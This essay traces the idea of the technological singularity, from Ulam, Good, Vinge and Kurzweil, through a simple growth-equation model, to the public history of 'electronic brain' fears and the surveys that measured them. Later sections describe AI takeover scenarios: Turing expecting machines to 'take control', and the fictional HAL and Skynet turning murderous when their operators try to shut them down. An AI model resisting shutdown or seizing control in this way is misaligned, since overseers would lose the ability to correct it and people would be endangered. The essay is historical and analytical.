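# The technological singularity in public debate: the fear that machines will outsmart humans

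## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to foresee or steer. Most versions involve a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Some people who expect such a system hope it will end disease and poverty. Others fear it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and they call both of these existential risks.

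People often use the word "singularity" to mean different things. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the dangers of AI, sorted the uses into accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon, and complained about people mashing them together into "Singularity paste". The complaint is fair, because someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and the evidence for each is different.

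### Accelerating change

The earliest of the three claims to carry the name comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) describes in one sentence a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's account of the conversation does not mention thinking machines.

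Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, later turned a similar idea into a numerical forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people expect the future to resemble the recent past, whereas technology grows exponentially, doubling repeatedly over equal periods of time. Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade and that the power of information technology per dollar doubles about every year. If progress doubled in pace each decade, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, since successive decades would bring 20, 40, 80 years' worth and so on, for a total of 20,460. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

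Kurzweil's date for the singularity rests mainly on hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument: he extrapolated how much computation a given sum would buy and combined this with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt human society. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, raising that threshold a thousandfold delays the date by only ten years. The date depends far more on whether the doubling continues and whether a lack of computing power was what held machines back.

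### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, which are then better at designing the next ones. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the underlying worry to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing remarked that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. Turing's passage does not include the feedback loop, which the British statistician I. J. Good described to an audience at IBM in December 1958.

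In the printed version of his lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good also suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it came close to a critical size, which would leave only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He wanted more research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen that interval and give people a chance to adapt.

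Later writers quote the version that Good published six years after the report, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine does it better than its human designers did. It designs a successor that is a better designer still, and that successor can build something its predecessor could not. After enough rounds, machines leave human intelligence far behind, without any human necessarily understanding the later designs. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to control it.

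I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His definition does not seem to guarantee this, because even if a machine could out-design every living engineer, each improvement could still be ten times harder than the last.

Against this he offers little more than a hunch that a machine of ordinary human ability could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost.

Later writers mostly replaced "ultraintelligence" with "superintelligence", the word the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in a 2014 book. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) object that people use such terms interchangeably. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, they also define two less advanced kinds of AI. Narrow AI handles particular tasks, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can carry out any cognitive task that a human can.

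### The horizon

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, took Good's idea further, arguing that our forecasts would stop working once something cleverer than us drove events. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this point came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Good had forecast, in a passage Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did.

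Vinge listed four routes to the singularity: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so, people might merge so closely with their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, attributes a good deal of public confusion to this variety. Writers who picture independent machines often foresee catastrophe, while those who picture enhanced humans usually foresee a golden age, and both groups call the outcome "the singularity".

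Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to illustrate why we might be unable to predict what a smarter mind will do. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. But a beginner who can't guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win. So the argument gives us much better reason to think we can't predict a superior mind's methods than to think we can't predict the outcomes, and Vinge himself went on to discuss mass unemployment and human extinction as possible results. Kurzweil also takes a middle position, comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer sees nothing, but pointing out that physicists have learned a fair amount about black holes from a distance.

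The three claims support each other in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky argues that their strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting a world that would be unpredictable under the strong horizon claim. They are also assuming that progress will continue at the same pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. Eden is more conciliatory and finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century. This description fits Vinge and Kurzweil but not Ulam's sentence, which doesn't include superintelligence.

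### Who used the word first

Ulam used the word "singularity" in print a quarter of a century before Vinge, though many accounts, including Yudkowsky's, credit Vinge alone with it. It is unclear from Ulam's sentence whether he or von Neumann chose the word, and Ulam gives no date for their conversation. Vinge said in 1993 that he believed the word was von Neumann's.

Vinge has a good claim to coining "technological singularity" and giving it its present meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry includes a 2001 interview in which he recalls first using the phrase on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, where he likened the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In the interview, he said that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable future,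 but that he differed in seeing the fundamental cause as technology creating something smarter than humans.

Eden traces the image to black holes rather than mathematics. This explanation fits Vinge's column but fits Ulam's wording less well, because Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value.

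### The feedback loop as a growth rule

A short equation shows what has to be true for Good's loop to run away. Let I stand for the intelligence of the machines and t for time in years:

dI/dt = c · I^p

The left side is the speed at which intelligence rises. The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent p determines how strongly the current level of intelligence, I, affects the speed of further improvement. When I doubles, that speed rises by a factor of 2^p, which is about 1.41 if p is 0.5, exactly 2 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 2.

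With starting values of I = 1 and c = 0.1 a year, intelligence at first rises at a rate of 0.1 a year, whatever the value of p.

| Value of p | Solution | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 2.00 | 10.00 | no finite value | – |

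With p = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. The intervals keep halving and add up to ten years, so I grows without limit as the tenth year approaches. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same 6.9 years. With p = 0.5, I keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The first takes about 8.3 years and the second about 11.7.

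For any p above 1, the value becomes infinite after a finite time. With these starting values, that time is 10/(p − 1) years, which is 20 years at p = 1.5 and 100 years at p = 1.1.

Nobody knows the value of p. Better designers make faster progress, which raises it. The easy improvements tend to be made first, which lowers it, as does any step that extra intelligence can't speed up, such as building a factory. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates the loop into software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, because each round requires training a new model, and chip production has the longest, because each round requires building new plants. The return could well differ between them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky frames the whole dispute as one about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment" and calls it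 an open problem.

I is also hard to measure. It has no agreed unit, and Eden notes that IQ scores lose their meaning for minds far beyond the human range. Even with a perfect unit, early data would do little to distinguish p = 0.5 from p = 1. After five years the table shows 1.56 for the first and 1.65 for the second, a gap that ordinary noise could hide.

In mathematics, according to the SF Encyclopedia, a singularity is a point where an equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results. If a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power p, it reaches a singularity only when p is above 1. An exponential curve such as Kurzweil's is the case p = 1. It has a finite value on every date, and nothing on the curve singles out 2045. Even a curve whose growth rate also doubled on a fixed schedule would stay finite. Kurzweil's wording allows for this when he writes,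 in a passage quoted by Business Insider, that growth will "appear to explode into infinity" from the limited perspective of contemporary humans.

Real machines run into physical limits, so an infinite answer only means that the rule has stopped applying. The mathematics still offers little reassurance, because an explosion in Good's sense does not need p above 1. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If every round takes equally long, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If c rises from 0.1 to 1 a year, exponential growth reaches about 22,000 after ten years, which would leave human intelligence far behind without a mathematical singularity.

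### Calculation and awakening

Good's loop concerns what machines can do. Public discussion usually brings in several other properties, perhaps because in people they all arrive together.

Good repeats a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. Creativity is the production of things that are new and valuable, whether or not the producer feels anything. Consciousness is having experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Sentience is the capacity to feel, including pleasure and pain. Surveys often use "sentience" to mean consciousness, though one can imagine a mind that sees colours but never enjoys or suffers anything. Autonomy is the capacity to choose and pursue actions without step-by-step direction. A Mars rover that picks its own way around rocks has a little autonomy, but few people think it can feel.

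Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers only intellectual activities. He asked separately, as an ethical problem, whether a machine could feel pain. Most people have to judge a machine's mind from its outward behaviour and from what they have heard about it. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for how much thinking, planning and feeling people attribute to an entity, regardless of how much it really has.

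People often hear about things through a frame, a shared way of describing something that shapes what they notice about it and what they conclude. For example, the same chess program can be described as a fast calculator or as an opponent with a plan. Listeners who hear the first description think of speed and expect the program to be useless for anything but chess, while those who hear the second start to wonder what else it might be planning.

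The calculation-only frame, a recurring description in the public history of AI, treats AI as computing power without creativity or consciousness. Good came close to this view in 1965 when he gave machines the advantage in routine calculation and humans the advantage in imagination. But he added that much of the imagination in chess reduces to routine, since ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, and so a machine might look imaginative even to its own programmer. People may also respond to a capable machine by changing which traits they consider essential to being human. The AI effect, as the term is used here, is the experimental finding that reading about AI advances makes people rate the traits machines seem to lack as more essential.

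The other description is the awakening story, in which a machine becomes conscious, acquires a will and turns on its makers. The best-known version is probably the *Terminator* films, in which an artificial superintelligence named Skynet sends killer robots after humanity. Eden calls the robot uprising a fairytale and reports that nearly all scholarly accounts reject it and see the danger in a machine's indifference to people rather than hatred of them. But some scholarly writing also uses the language of awakening. Vinge's first route to the singularity was the development of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, and he wrote that large networks might "wake up".

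People who think machines only calculate may find their lack of consciousness reassuring, while people who expect machines to awaken will watch for consciousness as the warning sign. Whether a machine would need to be conscious to be dangerous is a separate dispute, but no step in Good's loop requires consciousness.

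## Where did the picture of a machine that calculates but cannot create come from?

### Lovelace and Butler

The idea that a machine can calculate but not create is about a century older than the electronic computer. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave it its most famous wording in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. Babbage meant it to do arithmetic with columns of discs and to take its instructions from punched cards, like the ones that controlled the patterns in a Jacquard loom. In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

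Lovelace had a higher opinion of the engine than this suggests. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas about it, but she also expected that people who had overrated a new invention would later underrate it. She thought the engine had little in common with mere calculating machines because it could work on general symbols as well as numbers. If someone expressed the relations between musical notes in the right form, she wrote, the engine might compose music of any length and complexity.

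Lovelace thought a machine could compose music yet originate nothing, probably because she gave the credit to whoever worked out the rules of harmony and put them on the cards. If so, her point was mainly about where the ideas come from, and it doesn't imply that the music would be derivative or bad. If creativity only requires making something new and valuable, her composing engine might well be creative.

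Lovelace's longest worked example also shows that a machine that follows orders can produce results its owners did not know. She laid out, step by step, how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many parts of mathematics. It could calculate each one from those before it, for as long as anyone let it run. People would have to know the series of operations but not the answers, and she thought there might be useful results that nobody could obtain accurately in any other way.

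The English novelist Samuel Butler worried instead that machines might displace us. In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), and at greater length in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines and imagined them as a species. He was writing satire, but he took the question seriously. He later recalled wondering why machines should not eventually become as complicated as people, or at least complicated enough to count as living, given how hard people were working to make them so.

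Lovelace and Butler contradict each other less than they seem to. Lovelace was writing about what one machine can do with its instructions, while Butler was writing about a long line of machines that people keep improving for their own reasons. Even if each machine in that line were as unoriginal as Lovelace thought, its successors could still displace the people who make them.

### The ENIAC headlines

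Most people first heard of electronic computers in February 1946. On the 14th, the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton machine with over 17,000 vacuum tubes, which it had built for the US Army to calculate the paths of shells. The mathematician Arthur Burks pressed a button and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second. He then had it calculate the path of a shell that took 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC finished in 20 seconds, while a person with a desk calculator needed about three days.

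Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and analysed the nouns, adjectives and verbs their headlines used for the machine. "Brain" and "robot" appeared often, and many headlines made ENIAC sound intelligent, infallible or even conscious. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", and the *New York Post* told readers that the machine wouldn't look after the baby yet.

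Martin has good evidence of what editors printed but little of what readers believed. She took the articles from the files of a court case, which included the personal papers of one of ENIAC's inventors, and assumed that they were typical. She also sometimes favours the more dramatic category when sorting them. She lists the *Baltimore Sun*'s "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man" among the brains, although a brainchild is somebody's invention. Even so, 11 of the 37 examples in her lists are under the plainer heading of calculator or computer, including the one from the *New York Times*.

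The reassurance came from the same press conference, and in one case from the same article. Under the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", the *New York Journal-American* reported the War Department's warning that ENIAC did not replace "original, creative, human thinking". Minds like Einstein's would still have to formulate the ideas, but the machine could spare them the tedious detail. John Mauchly, who invented ENIAC with J. Presper Eckert, told the *Baltimore Sun* much the same. When a high-school algebra student wrote to him that autumn, Mauchly answered that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra. He added that bigger and faster machines made it more necessary to train students in mathematics.

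All of this was true of ENIAC, and it also suited the people who paid for the machine. Leading engineers at MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs had regarded ENIAC as a waste of government money. Martin thinks the press conference was partly an answer to them and partly a way to win public support for spending on the next machine, EDVAC. The demonstration with the shell was bound to help win that support. It is unclear whether officials also planned the reassurance, but it would not have harmed their case.

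Much the same thing happened in Britain nine months later, when *The Times* ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November 1946. Douglas Hartree, a physicist who had tested ENIAC in Philadelphia, wrote in to object, and the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the phrase "A Misleading Term". His reason, quoted by Gonçalves (2024) in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, was that such machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". This is close to Lovelace's wording, except that she did not write "only".

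Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, took both sides within the month. He directed the National Physical Laboratory, where Alan Turing was designing a computer called ACE. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) describes a radio talk in which Darwin hoped that ACE would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. But he wrote to *The Times* that the new machines would in no way replace thought and would increase the need for it.

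Martin quotes a newspaper cutting from that November that even attributes to Turing a warning that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". The newspaper may have credited the wrong man. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves compares the phrase with Turing's position in his dispute with Hartree, and it fits Hartree's position much better.

Hartree quoted Lovelace in a book of June 1949, and Gonçalves believes he was the first computer pioneer of the twentieth century to acknowledge her work. By then scientists had been telling newspapers for more than three years that computers don't think. So although Lovelace supplied a good quotation, the post-war picture of a machine that only calculates probably owes less to her than to the "brain" headlines, which made scientists feel they had to correct the public.

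British scientists made the same correction on the radio. In December 1946 Hartree conceded that a computer had limited judgement, since it could choose its next step by checking whether one number was bigger than another, but the programmer had to settle every possible course in advance. In 1950 the physicist Donald MacKay explained to listeners how computers store binary numbers, then said that such a machine lacks imagination and pursues only the purposes its designer gives it. Jones points out that nobody knew much about how human brains worked, so MacKay could not tell whether an equally detailed account of a brain would have sounded any less mechanical.

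### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, set machines a much harder standard in "The Mind of Mechanical Man", a lecture he gave to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) quotes the lecture's best-known passage. Jefferson would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by the chance fall of symbols. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work.

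Lovelace had been concerned with where the ideas came from, while Jefferson wanted to know what the composer felt. A machine could therefore write the finest sonnet in English and still fail his test. He tied creativity to consciousness, and people who argue that machines can only calculate have usually treated the two as a pair ever since. In the same lecture, he also complained that the concept of thinking like machines suited certain harmful political dogmas and eroded religious beliefs that had supported good conduct.

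*The Times* reported the lecture and asked Turing, who had moved to Manchester, for a response. He said he didn't think you could draw the line even at sonnets, though the comparison was perhaps a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The *British Medical Journal* assumed that he was not entirely serious. A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, took him seriously and wrote to *The Times*, urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He cited Butler's Erewhonians, who had guarded themselves against the possible hostility of the machines. Within five days, *The Times* had published both the claim that a machine could feel nothing and the fear that machines might turn on us.

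The argument continued at two seminars in Manchester that autumn. Until then Turing had been happy to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) traces the demand for human language to his critics, Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi thought chess proved little because people can write down its rules in full, and a machine can follow any such rules. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes Turing and others left of the October meeting, the mathematician Max Newman told Polanyi that logic could not settle the matter, because it rested on a belief that machines can't do anything radically new. People would have to investigate that by experiment.

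### How good were Turing's replies?

Turing published his full answer in October 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He considered the question whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. In one of his sample conversations, a player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. The same player takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by a hundred, so Turing was evidently not looking for calculating power.

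Turing considered nine objections to thinking machines and named one of them after Lovelace. His weakest reply to her is that machines often surprise him. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) explains that this happened when he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do, and that he conceded critics might attribute the surprise to him rather than to the machine. Surprise doesn't show that a machine has originated something, since dice often surprise people and originate nothing. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar that Turing turned a claim about originating things into one about surprising him.

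Turing's better reply applies the objection to people. He asked whether anyone can be certain that his own original work was not simply "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". A poet learns the language from other people and the sonnet form from other poets. If being taught rules out originality in a machine, it should also rule out originality in the poet. This shows only that Lovelace's objection is a bad reason to treat machines differently, not that a machine can originate anything.

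His best reply is that machines could learn. Hartree's argument depended on the programmer having thought out everything the machine might do. If a machine changes its own instructions based on experience, its programmer can decide how it learns without foreseeing what it will learn. *The Spectator* (1951) explained to general readers that a machine could go on modifying its program, depending on the data it received, until little or nothing of the original was left. A defender of Lovelace can answer that people still ordered the machine to learn in that way. That's true, but it no longer puts any obvious limit on what the machine might come up with.

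Turing did not claim to have proved this. He described some of his closing arguments as "recitations tending to produce belief". He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Programmers have since tested Lovelace's claim with machine-made pictures and music, among other things.

Jefferson's demand that a machine have feelings was harder to answer. Turing quoted it in full and replied that the only way to be certain a machine feels anything is to be that machine. The same is true of other people, yet everyone politely assumes that they have minds. He suspected that Jefferson would sooner accept a good conversation as evidence than doubt that his colleagues had minds. Turing imagined a conversation like an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student has understood something or has "learnt it parrot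 fashion". An examiner could ask the machine why it had chosen one word in its sonnet over another.

Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who had attended the Manchester seminars, was not persuaded. Mays (1952), in *Can Machines Think?*, pointed out that if a machine repeated "I feel toothache", nobody would take the words to mean what they mean when a person says them. People might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. This seems right about toothache, but a gramophone record would fail Turing's exam as soon as the examiner asked something its makers had not expected. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two founders of AI, strengthened the objection in a passage Gonçalves quotes, by imagining a machine that looks up every reply in a dictionary. Nobody could write a dictionary big enough for even a short free conversation, but the example shows that good answers don't guarantee that a machine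 is thinking.

So Turing's reply works against anyone who argues that machines can't think because nobody can prove they feel, but it is a much weaker reason to believe that they do feel. People have similar brains and bodies and a common ancestry, which gives them grounds beyond conversation for believing in each other's feelings. They don't have those grounds when a computer talks about its feelings. Turing may have seen this, since he wrote that he did not want to give the impression that there was no mystery about consciousness. He didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before deciding whether machines can think.

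After 1950, the claim that machines cannot create was no longer as secure as the claim that they cannot feel. People could test the first claim by looking at what machines produce, but neither Jefferson nor Turing had proposed a test that could tell whether a machine feels.

### Turing expects machines to take control

In the spring of 1951 the BBC broadcast five talks about computers. Jones found repeated assurances in them that computers are not intelligent in their own right. Hartree told listeners that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking", and Newman made a similar point. Turing disagreed in his own talk on 15 May. He said that speakers on the subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He could not offer such comfort because he believed there were no such limits.

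Few people can have heard him, because the talk went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual network, which had about 1 per cent of the radio audience in 1949.

In the talk, Turing also raised the possibility that machines might think more intelligently than we do. He thought that we would feel greatly humbled as a species even if we kept the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He said that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

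He went further in a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester around the same time. He asked his audience to assume that intelligent machines were possible and consider the consequences. He argued that the machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as they do in *Erewhon*.

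Turing probably wasn't just joking, since he had already written about people's unwillingness to accept machines as intellectual rivals in a 1948 report and again in his 1950 paper. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, nevertheless dismissed such passages in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff", and Turing did enjoy provoking people.

Turing gives reasons to expect that machines would overtake us in intelligence, but little reason to expect that the more intelligent party would end up in control, or that it would try to. However, his argument doesn't rely on the machines becoming conscious or hating anyone. The "grain of comfort" would be no protection against such machines, because one could be cleverer than everyone alive without ever enjoying a sonnet.

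### The industry's campaign against the "electronic brain"

Office workers had a more practical reason than Jefferson to dislike talk of mechanical brains, because the machines might replace them. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s that Charles Yood, a history student, found in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, an angry boss tells an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. In the film *Desk Set* (1957), a television network's new computer fires the whole research department, the head of the network and the engineer who installed it.

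According to Yood, manufacturers responded with a full-scale publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the idea that the electronic brain would destroy jobs. Their motive was largely commercial. Before a company bought a computer, efficiency experts usually asked the staff to explain the routine parts of their work. Workers took this to mean that the machine would replace them, whatever management promised.

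Yood suggests that the image of the giant brain was perhaps the biggest reason computers took so long to reach their potential in business, but his other explanations seem at least as good. The machines of the early 1950s could do little beyond simple tasks such as payroll, and nobody knew how to program the personal dealings that go into ordinary business decisions. Senior executives also disliked handing their data to younger managers.

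The campaign's main message was roughly true at the time, if one counts only layoffs. A 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies found that nine of the 2,800 employees affected by the installation of a large computer lost their jobs. But Yood points out that this figure is a bit misleading. Some companies moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed, so jobs could disappear without anyone being fired.

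The industry had also helped create the image it was fighting. Consultants assured executives that computers could beat people at many business tasks, while staff heard that computers could not think. In a 1961 speech, the president of the computer maker Remington Rand repeated the claim that one top American physicist with a powerful computer could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the first book about electronic computers for a general audience was Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), which had a chapter on how society might control them.

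### What did the public believe?

Yood does not measure whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, but surveys from 1963 onwards give a rough idea of what people believed. Robert Lee carried out the first and published it in 1970. Morrison (1983), in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, sums up the two views Lee found: computers as "beneficial tools of mankind" and computers as "awesome thinking machines".

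Martin lists the statements behind the second view. Respondents could agree that computers think like human beings, that they make you feel machines can be smarter than people, that there is no limit to what they can do, that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening" and that they stagger the imagination. The wording is a problem because one statement uses the newspapers' own phrase and the set lumps together admiration, fear and a belief about how computers work. Someone who found computers amazing but didn't believe they could think would still have scored quite high.

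According to Martin, later surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 also found that a significant number of people saw computers as awesome thinking machines, though she doesn't give the percentages. She concludes that the press shaped these attitudes. This is plausible, but nobody had surveyed the public before the ENIAC headlines, and by 1963 people had also seen films, advertisements and cartoons about computers.

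A Canadian survey allows a closer look. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports interviews with 1,030 people across Canada in June 1971, carried out for the federal Department of Communications. Interviewers asked which of three descriptions fitted the computer. Sixty per cent chose a very efficient mathematical machine, 19 per cent another appliance and 16 per cent an intelligent machine. Fewer than half of those who chose the last description, or 7 per cent of the whole sample, thought it more intelligent than the average person. The interviewers also asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements:

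| Statement | Agree | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | 53% | 30% | 16% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% | 9% |

Only 16 per cent considered the computer intelligent, although 53 per cent saw almost no limit to what it could do. Part of the gap comes from the format. People had to pick one of three descriptions, and somebody who picked "mathematical machine" may also have thought the computer intelligent. But only 14 per cent agreed that computers can think the way humans can, a statement they could accept without rejecting any other.

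At most 16 per cent of the sample can have been in both groups, so at least 37 per cent of Canadians saw almost no limit to what computers could do without choosing to describe them as intelligent machines. "Almost no limit" is vague, and some of these people may have been thinking of space travel or very large payrolls. Still, many people seem to have accepted something like the calculation-only frame while expecting enormous things from computers, so the frame doesn't necessarily make people complacent about what machines can do.

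It did not stop them worrying either. Sixty-two per cent agreed that computers make you feel people are just becoming numbers, 55 per cent that computers will make people think less, and 28 per cent felt that computers would take over their personal lives. The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. The strongest group, about depersonalisation and loss of control, accounted for 17.4 per cent of the variation in the answers, compared with 4.5 per cent for the group about the computer as a "supermachine". These figures partly depend on how many questions the researchers asked about each subject, but they suggest that Canadians differed more over what computers would do to their lives than over whether computers had superhuman powers.

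Other surveys found similar worries. Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* reports answers that the magazine *Creative Computing* collected from 843 people in the United States and Germany in 1975. Most were optimistic, and about 85 per cent thought that computers would improve education. But more than a third felt that computers dehumanise society to some extent, and about a quarter thought that they take more jobs than they create. A third of the respondents had training or experience in computing, so the sample was not typical of the public. In Australia, Morrison found much concern about unemployment, dehumanisation and the control that computers could exercise over people's lives. Fears about jobs persisted despite the industry's campaign to persuade people that computers were not brains.

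None of these surveys included a direct question about whether intelligent machines might take over the world, as some modern ones do. But a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarises, did include one. Respondents were roughly divided between those who considered an AI takeover a negligible risk and those who considered it a substantial one, while far fewer called the risk overwhelming.

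## How did the singularity become a public story?

When Vinge put the technological singularity into print in 1983, audiences had been watching artificial beings turn on their makers for about sixty years. Nearly all of them had a will of their own, which Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not require. So when scientists and businessmen began to warn the public that machines might outsmart us, most people already knew a story about it, and those giving the warnings often borrowed from it.

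### Machines with a will

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, considers the play the first science-fiction story in which humanoid machine workers rise up against their masters. Čapek's robots have artificial flesh and work in factories, so they draw more on the labour disputes of the time than on calculating machines.

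Computers took over the villain's role in the 1960s. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL, a red light with a calm voice, murders most of the crew. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, Skynet tries to exterminate humanity to preserve itself. Turing had suggested turning off the power as a precaution, but in both stories this provokes the machine. HAL attacks after learning that the astronauts plan to disconnect it, and Skynet starts its war when its operators try to shut it down. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won, and people live in a simulation without knowing it.

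Goode finds that in all of these stories a machine becomes conscious, rebels against its creators and turns into something they never intended. This plot fits Skynet better than HAL, which tells an astronaut that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. One can read HAL as following its orders too faithfully, which is closer to the danger Bostrom later described than anything Skynet does.

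In two more recent films, the machines are conscious but don't hate people. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an AI companion, who outgrows him and leaves to join a group of AIs that keeps upgrading itself. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava escapes from her inventor and leaves the young man who helped her locked inside the building, apparently because she doesn't care what happens to him. *Her* comes fairly close to Vinge's singularity, since the machines improve themselves until people can no longer follow them. Hardly anyone in the film seems to be in danger, though.

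Fiction has always had friendly machines too, such as Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey built-in laws, complained of a "Frankenstein complex", the fear that our machines will bring disaster despite every safeguard. But *Terminator* has had more influence on how people talk about AI. Goode notes that some journalists use Skynet as shorthand for the threat from advanced AI, while others use it to mock anyone who takes such threats seriously. Either way, readers learn to associate the danger with a machine becoming self-aware.

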